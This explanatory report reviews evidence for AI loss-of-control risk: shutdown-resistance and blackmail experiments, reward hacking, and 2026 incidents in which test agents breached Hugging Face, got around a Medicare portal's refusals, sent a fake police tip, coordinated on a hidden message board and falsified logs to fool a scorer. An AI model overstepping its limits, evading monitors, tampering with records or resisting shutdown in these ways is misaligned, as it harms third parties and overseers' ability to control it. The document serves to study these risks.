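Properties with the same label are supported by very different amounts of evidence. The verdict on goal misgeneralisation rests on one study, and Uuk and colleagues suspect that the behaviour in it may have been merely erratic. Strategic deception has seven studies: four weakly positive, two speculative and one weakly negative. It is the only property that stays at least weakly plausible under strict scoring, but most of the researchers prompted or strongly steered the model towards deceiving. None of the studies settles whether a model would begin to deceive because of its training alone.

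The two studies reached different conclusions about autonomous replication. One reported that models could copy themselves without human help. The other tested the component skills separately and found that models fell short of what replication would require. Neither study had a model obtain resources, avoid detection and keep its copies running under realistic conditions.

In one of the two studies of reward hacking, researchers trained models on a series of tasks that became easier to cheat at. A few of the models then rewrote the function that scored them, which nobody had trained them to do. This happened in less than 1% of attempts, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating by more recent models in all of its evaluations of cyber capability.

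The review's conclusion about situational awareness is probably its most outdated. It rests largely on the best-designed study in the review, the only one rated "highly" in either direction, in which models failed at tasks that required them to understand their own situation. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. This was one agent on one platform, but the ability matters for every other test because a system that can tell who is testing it may behave differently for them.

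### Why no study reached high external validity

On external validity, 24 of the 25 pairs scored "proceed with caution" and one scored "insufficient". Of the 75 individual ratings behind those scores, only two were "reasonable". To earn that rating, a study should include several families of models, resemble real use, try different prompts and check whether the models recognised the test.

Researchers with enough time and money could meet many of these conditions, but the most dangerous properties are harder to test. A realistic test of whether an agent would spread across the internet and resist removal would have to let it try on computers whose owners had not agreed to take part. Uuk and colleagues therefore suggest that responsible research may never reach high external validity for these properties. They describe this as a ceiling on the evidence, which does not show that the capability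 is absent. Sceptics can therefore always object that the setting was artificial, and a regulator who waits for a fully realistic demonstration may not see one until an accident happens.

A short test may also miss behaviour that takes time to appear. Before Anthropic let its staff use its Claude Mythos Preview model widely as an agent in 2026, it gave the model a 24-hour alignment review. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on networked computers were hard to reproduce in such a short review.

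Uuk and colleagues chose studies partly for their influence, and striking positive results attract more attention than null ones. Their selection therefore probably favours evidence of danger, but it still supported no conclusion stronger than "weakly plausible".

### Palisade's shutdown tests

According to the argument from instrumental convergence, a system will resist being switched off if that would stop it from finishing its task. In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a non-profit organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested this prediction. They gave a model a series of simple problems, which it requested one at a time. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would run a script to shut the model down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) reports that a model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

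Schlatter and colleagues ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Even with an explicit instruction not to interfere with a shutdown, the highest rate of interference was 97%. But the models differed greatly, and the results changed with the wording of the instruction and its position in the prompt.

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind had already offered a less alarming explanation of Palisade's first results. Palisade had told the model to complete the problems and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent it from completing them, without stating which took priority. Rajamanoharan and Nanda read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out and found that the model treated the problems as its main job. When they added a statement that allowing shutdown took priority, Gemini and two OpenAI models no longer resisted shutdown.

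Their reply shows that resistance in these models did not require a drive to survive, which is consistent with the theory, since it never assumed one. The reply also suggests that the tendency was weak, because one sentence removed it. Palisade's later trials suggest that this remedy does not work for every model. An owner cannot rely on it either, because people often give conflicting instructions without noticing. The bakery's owner, for example, wanted to keep both flour in stock and money in the bank, but told his agent about only one of these goals.

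"Revisiting the shutdown problem" separates three claims that such tests might support: that some leading systems resist shutdown in some situations, that some future systems will probably do so unless developers intervene substantially, and, most seriously, that some will resist even when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Palisade's results support the first claim, but the paper questions whether they support the last. According to the paper, most of the results for twelve of the models could count as evidence against widespread resistance, and the experiment is probably not strong evidence about cases where both the shutdown request and the reasons for it are clear. Continuing to run would have caused no harm in Palisade's test, so the test could not show whether a model accepts shutdown when more is at stake.

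### Anthropic's blackmail scenario

In a 2025 study of *agentic misalignment*, Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic placed 16 models from several developers in fictional companies, with access to email and freedom to act. In the best-known scenario, the model reads that an executive plans to shut it down that afternoon and that he is having an affair. The researchers counted how often each model threatened to expose the affair.

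In one version, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80%. Direct instructions against such behaviour lowered the rates, but not to zero.

Lynch told the magazine Transformer that the researchers got this result by repeatedly closing off the model's alternatives. If a model tried to email the chief executive instead, they added a line to the prompt that made him unreachable. He defended the method as a way to educate people about the risks with a demonstration "which is as shockingly harmful as possible". The Transformer article, *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, also includes criticism from AISI, whose researchers compared such tests to the ape-language studies of the 1970s. They complained that many tests relied on anecdotes, lacked hypotheses and control conditions, and led people to exaggerated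 conclusions.

Uuk and colleagues object more specifically that the test may have measured problem-solving more than self-preservation, because the scenario left a harmful act as the model's only way to keep pursuing its goal. Some models justified what they did by the company's interests and not their own survival. The result is still useful to anyone who has to rely on a developer's training, because it shows that the training of many 2025 models did not reliably prevent a serious wrong when no alternatives remained. The 96% figure applies only to the scenario the researchers built and is not the chance that an office assistant blackmails its manager.

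### AISI's 122 runs with live internet

In July 2026 AISI carried out a routine test of seven models. According to OpenAI, each agent had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. The prompt identified the networks in scope and named several systems that were out of scope. AISI gave the agents access to the open internet because a human attacker would have it and because the agents needed to download tools. AISI also ran the test without the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous uses.

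AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent attempted a *supply-chain attack*, in which malicious code is planted in software that other people rely on. It proposed the code to a real open-source project and used invented identities to press a volunteer maintainer to accept it, but he refused. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the actions, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

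AISI had given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their sandbox. Shutdown worked, as it did for the bakery owner, and staff stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert on 28 July. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July and went unnoticed for three days. AISI had no monitor on the test itself, and general security monitoring picked up the activity.

The counts imply that 9 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%, included an unsanctioned action, compared with 1 of 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol and none of the 44 runs of the other five models. The samples are small, and one event in 35 runs is compatible with a true rate from under 0.1% to about 15%. The runs were also not independent, because one agent left behind accounts and instructions that later agents found and used. AISI states that most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained line of activity.

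AISI accepts some responsibility. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the permitted scope, and nobody had explicitly told the agent to avoid the open internet or not to deceive people. But neither fault fully explains the behavior, since in some runs an agent overstepped even though it had the information it needed to solve the task without doing so.

In October, AISI ran follow-up experiments to test whether Mythos 5 simply did not know that its targets were real. It gave the model a standard summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether continuing would be harmful. When the researchers edited the summary to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the rate of attack did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026). When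 asked directly, the model often agreed that the attack would cause harm and then carried on. In its written reasoning, the model also mistook real targets for simulated ones but never the reverse, which is hard to explain as random confusion.

Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the original transcript. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The 83% is compatible with the 21% above because the replays start after the model has already failed at the task and reached a point that most runs never reach. The other models began the attack much less often from the same point, so the faulty test cannot be the whole explanation.

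These replays address part of AISI's criticism of the 2025 tests. They change one fact at a time and compare several models from the same starting point, so they have the control conditions that critics said the blackmail scenario lacked.

### GPT-6 Astra in simulation

AISI then ran this kind of test in a simulation, where nobody outside could be harmed, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release in September 2026. With the cyber classifiers off, Astra carried out a supply-chain attack that nobody had sanctioned in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did. Astra still occasionally completed such an attack after AISI reworded the instructions to limit the test to a list of local systems. These figures come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

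Unlike the older models, Astra often asked for permission first. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. In the off-switch game, a robot that asks before acting is safe because it gets information from the owner's answer. Here the reply contained no information about whether the attack was acceptable, so asking provided no protection. A business that automates approvals to save time would recreate the same problem.

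OpenAI's own test, which measured whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when a task is difficult or impossible, ranked the two models in the opposite order. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its scope in 48% of cases and Astra in none. Both results can be correct, because the tests used different tasks and counted different things. OpenAI had designed its test around lessons from an earlier incident, and a clean score on a familiar kind of failure is weak evidence about an unfamiliar kind. In a later note in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

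Some of the gap between Astra and Sol in AISI's simulation may reflect skill. AISI's headline figure counts only completed attacks, so it leaves out models that tried and failed, and Astra is far better at this kind of work. In a later AISI test, described by Mathur in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Astra broke through a simulated company network in all 11 completed runs and its successor did so in all 12, while Sol never did. The researchers had asked for that attack and kept the internet off, so the test measured ability rather than obedience. But an agent that oversteps no more often than its predecessor is still more dangerous to third parties if it succeeds more often.

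### What removing safeguards does to a result

AISI and OpenAI ran these tests without the filters that protect commercial products. The results estimate what the model does when nothing blocks it. They are a poor estimate of how often customers would see the behaviour, because OpenAI's standard safeguards are designed to stop it. Anthropic likewise said its internal systems would have flagged Mythos 5's conduct immediately.

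There are still good reasons to test models without filters. If a filter blocks every attempt, the tester learns nothing about how the model would behave if the filter failed. Some people, including the developer's own staff and approved security firms, also use models with fewer restrictions, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its filters.

Combining the two kinds of evidence also requires measuring how often the safeguards miss harmful attempts. If an unprotected model attempts something harmful in 6% of runs and a filter stops 99 of every 100 attempts, about 6 attempts in 10,000 runs get through. This estimate assumes that the filter works equally well on every attempt, and would be wrong if the filter missed the attempts the model makes most often. Help Net Security reports AISI's view that sandboxing and monitoring may also be needed, and that both could become less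 reliable as models get better at escaping and harder to oversee.

### When a model recognises the test

Models may behave better when something in the prompt reveals a test. In Anthropic's blackmail study, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the scenario was real, compared with 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers did not assign these beliefs at random, so other factors may explain part of the difference. Even so, the gap is large enough that a low rate of misbehaviour from a model that has recognised a test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

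A model that takes its surroundings for a simulation may also do things it would otherwise avoid, because nobody appears to be at risk. The test then overstates how likely the model is to do those things when it believes the people involved are real. AISI names awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its Astra result, but does not claim to know which way it affected the result.

A model that believes it is in a test can do real harm if it is wrong. In company tests, Claude breached real organisations after Anthropic told it that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected it to the internet. Mythos 5 did not stop even when told the truth about its target. Evaluators would therefore be unwise to treat a model's belief that it was being tested as a complete excuse, or to expect more realistic scenarios to fix the problem. Realism reduces one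 source of error, but giving the model live access to achieve it puts outsiders at risk.

### Why a low rate still matters

Suppose an agent breaks its instructions in a harmful way in 0.1% of runs. Most users would never see it happen, but the expected number of harmful violations over 10,000 runs is 10. A company with many customers can reach 10,000 runs in a day.

Tests of ordinary size are poor at detecting rare failures. If a failure occurs once in a thousand runs on average, a test of 122 runs has only about an 11% chance of including one, and a tester needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. If 122 runs produce no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 2.4%, at 95% confidence.

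Whether the failures are independent affects their timing but not their expected number. If many businesses run the same model and encounter the same trigger, as the bakeries did with the harvest report, all ten failures could happen at once.

OpenAI has run a test large enough to measure rates this low. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that a simulation of 54,218 tasks produced 34 serious flags for Astra, against 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Within the simulation, the flagged actions included reading workplace messages and disabling a safeguard on a live system. Not every flagged action would necessarily cause harm, and some might have affected nobody outside the company. Astra's rate was about 0.06%, roughly half of Sol's if both models faced the same number of tasks, though Astra searched for credentials more often. A test of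 122 runs would almost certainly have missed the difference in rates.

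## What happened when companies lost control of their own systems

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic agents overstepped their limits on computers owned by real organisations. These incidents happened during routine training and testing, not in staged studies, and the companies discovered most of them weeks later. The largest was the breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and datasets. It is also the best documented, because OpenAI's August technical report gives dates for what its agents did and what its staff noticed and decided.

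### The breach of Hugging Face

OpenAI ran its agents in sandboxes. Most of the agents were supposed to work alone, and many had no internet access. But they shared one service, a package manager called Artifactory that they could install software from.

On 8 May, an agent in an OpenAI training run received a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through Artifactory, a package manager, but failed and accidentally left a file there. On 12 May, another agent lacked a file it needed and left a note on Artifactory asking others to upload it. From 13 May, other agents found notes like this and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

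By 26 May agents were using Artifactory to reach the internet. Around then an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using the board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this led to a halt.

On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test called ExploitGym gained administrator rights over Artifactory. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. The staff who responded traced the activity to ExploitGym and recognised that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route into the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. This may be partly because people expect an agent in a hacking test to probe a network.

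The agents continued until their traffic knocked Artifactory out late on 4 July. On 5 July responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline, and over two days they removed the login the agents shared and blocked the route they had used. Rebuilding the service also wiped the message board, but the leaders of the response did not know the board existed. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents were back on the internet. They had a new message board later that day.

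On 10 July an agent found 14 Hugging Face access tokens that users had left exposed online, and posted them to the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, took full control of at least one machine, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also took credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They went from one worker to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines in less than 13 hours. They used a stranger's program, running on the cloud service Modal, as a base for the attack.

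Hugging Face cut off the intruders' access on 13 July and disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether the intruders had touched its data.

OpenAI's own alert, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, concerned agents that had moved on to its internal systems. Staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In that time, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from an internal store. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved on an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, they learned that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. OpenAI announced its part in the breach on 21 July.

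### Sixty-eight days

| Interval | Days |
|---|---|
| First note between agents (12 May) to the alert that led OpenAI to stop the runs (19 July) | 68 |
| First internet access through Artifactory (26 May) to that alert | 54 |
| Alert after which staff let the run continue (27 June) to the start of the intrusion (11 July) | 14 |
| Start of the intrusion to OpenAI's alert | 8 |
| Hugging Face's disclosure (16 July) to OpenAI's discovery of the link (20 July) | 4 |

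During the 68 days, OpenAI's staff saw part of the problem about two weeks after the first note, again on day 46, and again on day 54. Unlike Wiener's operator, OpenAI got signals in time, but they went to different people, none of whom knew about the whole problem. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, that some of these signals should have triggered an earlier response.

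OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads the reasoning that models write out as they work, would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, though OpenAI improved its monitors' ability to spot this kind of behaviour after it knew what to look for. It had such monitors before July but did not run them on these tests. An earlier page would have helped only if somebody acted on it. Staff had received an alert two weeks before the breach, and by 27 June they had established that the activity was real. OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts may therefore matter more than the monitoring, because responders must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

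OpenAI took longer to stop the model than to stop the test. By 23 July, its teams had reported shutting down everything running on the model family most responsible, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it found one more version from the same family still running. There is no sign that this version resisted shutdown, but OpenAI could not switch it off while unaware that it was running.

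### Twelve hundred agents and a check that did not exist

OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the July tests. About 1,200 of them found the main message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Among the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

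Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the ExploitGym scorer worked, and less to steal answers. To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to break into a program and retrieve a flag, as in AISI's July test. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the public paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they spent days looking for a way to fool this check. OpenAI's version of the test did not include the check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their flags at the start.

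Some agents stopped working on their own tasks. One acted as coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments to others. Agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to make them fail their own task but would give the rest information about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached some milestones that no single agent of similar ability could have reached.

The agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions, again to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all from small trials. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, though the two accounts may concern different attempts or logs. The deception in the trials did leave traces, because the transcripts recorded the steps an agent had to take to set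 it up.

The outside investigation was more independent than a company's own report, but OpenAI set its boundaries. The three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so many and so long that the researchers relied on AI agents they call "often-unreliable" to do much of the reading. OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact non-public information. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how OpenAI handled the response. The account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes from OpenAI alone, although a company has little reason to invent facts that embarrass it.

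### The causes OpenAI names

OpenAI blames four patterns in the models' behaviour: reward hacking, persisting at tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without authorisation, and adopting goals from other agents.

Much of this began with impossible tasks. Before the breach, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Relative to their number, the unsolved tasks came up about 47 times as often as the others. An unsolved task is not necessarily impossible, but ExploitGym's creators had warned that some tasks might be. Agents that worked for longer were also more likely to find the board. OpenAI had allowed some agents far more reasoning than its commercial products do, because it wanted to measure the most they could do.

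OpenAI had also unintentionally rewarded similar behaviour in training. It asked one agent to recreate a program without seeing the original. The agent found a flaw in the set-up, copied the original and received a high reward. When OpenAI reviewed its records, it found that this kind of probing had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Data sharing between agents that were supposed to be separate had increased too.

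The fourth pattern is that an agent's own restraint can be weak in a group. One agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation. GPT-6 Astra similarly mistook an automated reply for approval in AISI's simulation. A few agents did refuse. Some left the board after noting that the activity was unethical, and others tried to stop a transfer of private data.

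OpenAI is still responsible for the set-up, and does not claim otherwise. The agents ran without the filters, monitors and detailed instructions that OpenAI gives its commercial products. In a test after the breach, OpenAI found that its production instructions and software could cut the frequency of attacks on infrastructure by a factor of more than 100.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's review of its records after July turned up an older case in Australia. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research public spending on medicines. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one health agency and turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, which administers the Medicare health scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the refusals, read internal files and settings, and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI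 found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer", while Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

The delay caused more anger than the damage did. Emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out in order, show that OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Four weeks later, on 10 September, it emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff there checked the inbox once a day and found the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials did not hear of it until nine days after the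 email. About 92 days therefore passed between the breach and the news reaching the top of government, and OpenAI was responsible for 83 of them. (The widely reported figure of 84 days counts from 18 June, the date in the United States.)

According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models on 16 September, along with six reports, none of which appeared to mention Medicare. Cases that affect a third party go on what OpenAI calls its "Slow Track". Delaying public notice makes sense because it is dangerous to publicise a flaw before its owner has fixed it, but that is also a reason to tell the owner at once.

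### Anthropic's four breaches and its October report

Anthropic began to search its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and stopped all its hacking tests that day. A week later it reported three incidents, the earliest from April. It had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic later expanded the search to 481 million transcripts and raised the count to four incidents. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts*. The tests were supposed to be offline, but a misunderstanding with the partner had left them connected to the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four runs. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and an unreleased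 research model attacked other outside systems.

On 9 October Anthropic reported a further set of cases, which it had found in late September. It considered them less severe, with "minimal real-world impact". Ghaffary, in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*, notes that they involved federal, state and local government sites. ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題*, a Japanese report, describes several of them:

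- Claude Mythos Preview was using a university's public analysis tool for a scientific task when the tool returned an error. The model found a flaw in the site and ran its calculation on the university's server.
- An unreleased model could not open the mock government form that a test provided, so it went to the real agency's site and submitted the form there.
- Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to fill in a form but not to send it. The model sent it, apparently because it expected another confirmation page.
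- Haiku 4.5 also sent a police department an invented sighting in an unsolved murder. The site classed the message as spam, and it never reached a detective.

An Anthropic AI model sent the Philadelphia police a fake tip about a murder case on 18 July, and Anthropic told them about it on 8 October, 82 days later. In The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the police call the delay "unacceptable". According to The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве*, Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department, which did not process them. The Insider adds that OpenAI's agents behaved in unplanned ways on the sites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. Transluce, a research laboratory, recorded a crude and unsuccessful attack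 on the Department of Education's site by agents that were probably OpenAI's.

| Case | What happened | Who noticed | Days until the developer detected it | Days until it told the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | Agents broke into production systems, 11–13 July | Hugging Face, then OpenAI | 8 to an alert, 9 to the link | 9, when the victim already knew of the intrusion |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | An agent got around blocks and read internal files, 19 June | OpenAI, in a later review | At most 54 | 83 |
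| Anthropic: tests from one partner | Models attacked real systems in four incidents, from April | Anthropic, in a later review | 84 to 113 for the earliest | At least 84 for the earliest |
| Anthropic: police tip | A model sent a false witness report, 18 July | Anthropic, in a later review | About 65 to 74 | 82 |

The table gives date ranges where Anthropic dated an event only to a month or part of one. The developer's live monitoring did not catch the harm to an outsider while it was happening in any of the four cases. Hugging Face found its own intruder, and the companies found the other cases by searching old records. They began searching seriously only after the Hugging Face intrusion, so the smaller cases might have stayed unknown without it.

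### Escapes, open doors and missed warnings

News reports described most of these cases as escapes, but the failures differ and so do the remedies.

An agent *escapes* when it defeats a barrier that was working as its builder intended. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a sandbox that OpenAI had tested. They combined flaws in Artifactory that neither OpenAI nor the software's maker knew about. The remedy is several independent barriers, so that one unknown flaw is not enough to let an agent out.

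In Anthropic's four breaches, a misconfigured barrier left the connection open from the start, so no agent had to break out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August, reports that when the company ran tests inside its own sandbox software, automated monitors found no case of a model breaking through to reach outside systems. They did find incorrect settings that models had exploited, though without compromising anything outside. Someone can fix a misconfiguration in minutes by checking whether the internet is reachable before the test begins.

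A *missed warning* is a failure of the people in charge, and the June decision at OpenAI is the clearest example. Better barriers would not have fixed it. The message board is harder to classify. OpenAI wanted to keep its agents apart, but it gave them a shared login to a service that does not separate its users. Since there was no barrier to break through, the agents could simply leave notes for each other.

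The Medicare case and those in Anthropic's October report fit none of these descriptions, because the developer had allowed the agent onto the internet and the barriers it crossed belonged to somebody else: a refused request, a terms-of-use page, and a form meant for people with something to report. A sandbox protects against this only if it removes the internet access that the task needs. This is also the situation closest to ordinary commercial use, such as the bakery's purchasing agent, which has to be online to buy flour.

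### METR's 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, the nearest thing to a public register, lists 44 cases in which an agent took steps clearly against its user's intentions. METR scores each case for overreach, meaning how far the agent knowingly exceeded its task, and for deception. In 25 cases the agent did both to some degree, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 cases if someone had applied it.

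METR first published the count in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, so the count does not include the Hugging Face breach. The trial falsifications in July went somewhat further than one would expect from the register's reassuring finding about evidence, though they also left traces.

The 44 cases are a selection. METR drew 18 from its own tests of companies' models, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 successful cheats after what it calls a quick review. Another 24 came from public documents, and companies shared the last two anonymously. METR left out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as the blackmail scenario, so the list is more relevant to ordinary use. An AI model scored the cases within each level of severity.

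Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from documents that Anthropic publishes about its models and three from an OpenAI blog post. None came from Google or Meta, though both took part in the assessment behind the list. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that both supplied METR with their most capable internal models and non-public information. Some of the 18 cases from METR's tests may therefore involve their models, and either company may have supplied one of the two anonymous cases. The absence of named Google and Meta incidents is weak evidence that they have better control, because a company that publishes long accounts of its models' faults will dominate any list compiled from such accounts.

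METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not catch. It emerged over the summer that Anthropic's first breach had already happened, unnoticed, when METR published its count in May.

### Did the agents "go rogue"?

When OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, much of the press reported that its models had gone rogue. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) describes a debate over how far AI agents can act on their own. Some critics thought the framing was convenient for OpenAI. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that the announcement was primarily publicity, though also an admission. "Rogue" suggests that the machine is to blame and advertises how capable it is. The word may also matter in court, since Hutchins points out that hacking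 offences depend on whether somebody acted knowingly.

There is a strong case that the companies simply failed to set limits. OpenAI gave agents impossible tasks, rewarded them in training for finding ways around obstacles, gave them a shared login, turned off the safeguards and did not run its monitors. When its staff saw the result, they let it continue. Anthropic told its models that a live connection was a simulation. In the police tip case, the instructions prohibited creating accounts and submitting anything destructive, but did not explicitly prohibit submitting forms. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and none of these cases requires a hidden wish for freedom to explain it.

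The behaviour seems to have depended on what OpenAI had trained the model to do as well as on how capable it was. The OpenAI model mainly responsible was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, but OpenAI had trained the main model to persist and to work with other agents. The comparison is loose because OpenAI does not say how many agents ran on each model.

Others argue that the cases show control weakening as systems improve. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to admit what the breach implied. (Its columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic.) Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter by one of the three outside investigators, calls the breach a major warning shot and possibly the last. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), AI labs can no longer guarantee that agents will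 stay inside their test environments, and researchers expect better security alone will not prevent similar incidents.

There is also evidence for this view. Carelessness can explain why OpenAI's agents got out the first time, but it explains less of what happened in July. By then a security team had found the compromise, closed the routes it knew of and rebuilt the service, and the agents still found new routes within two days. Some limits were also in place. Anthropic had told Haiku 4.5 not to send the form, and the Medicare portal had refused the agent's requests. In July, several agents wrote that the attack was probably unauthorised but continued with it. Some had also drifted from trying to pass their assigned test to pursuing the group's aims, which is at least part of what people mean by "rogue".

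The two views conflict less than their supporters suggest. A weaker agent facing an impossible task and a badly configured sandbox would have failed the task and done no harm. As agents get better at finding gaps, the same carelessness has worse consequences, so builders have to make fewer mistakes to stay as safe as before. The main disagreement is over whether competent precautions are enough. Even a hundredfold reduction like OpenAI's would leave seven of 700 attackers, and in July one agent's discovery of exposed tokens was enough to equip the rest. Anthropic's finding that no model broke out of its own sandbox software is more encouraging, but it comes from one company's automated check of its own records.

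The summer's cases don't show whether the problem was mostly negligence, because some precautions were missing in every case. Later events could partly settle the question. Negligence was mostly to blame if the incidents stop once companies run their monitors, check their settings and act on alerts, but not if agents keep getting through barriers that competent people had tested and were watching. "Rogue" is accurate in the sense that no human ordered the attack, but the word is misleading if it suggests that nobody could have prevented it.

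### Why the cases do not give a rate

Dividing the number of incidents by the number of runs can make the risk look smaller than it is. Anthropic found four breaches in 481 million transcripts, or about one in 120 million, but most of those transcripts may have offered no chance to attack anything, because the model had no internet connection or was doing harmless work. Anthropic also counted four attacks on one website as a single incident, and could count only the breaches its search recognised. After it extended the search to tests that were meant to be online, the October report added cases that the earlier count had missed.

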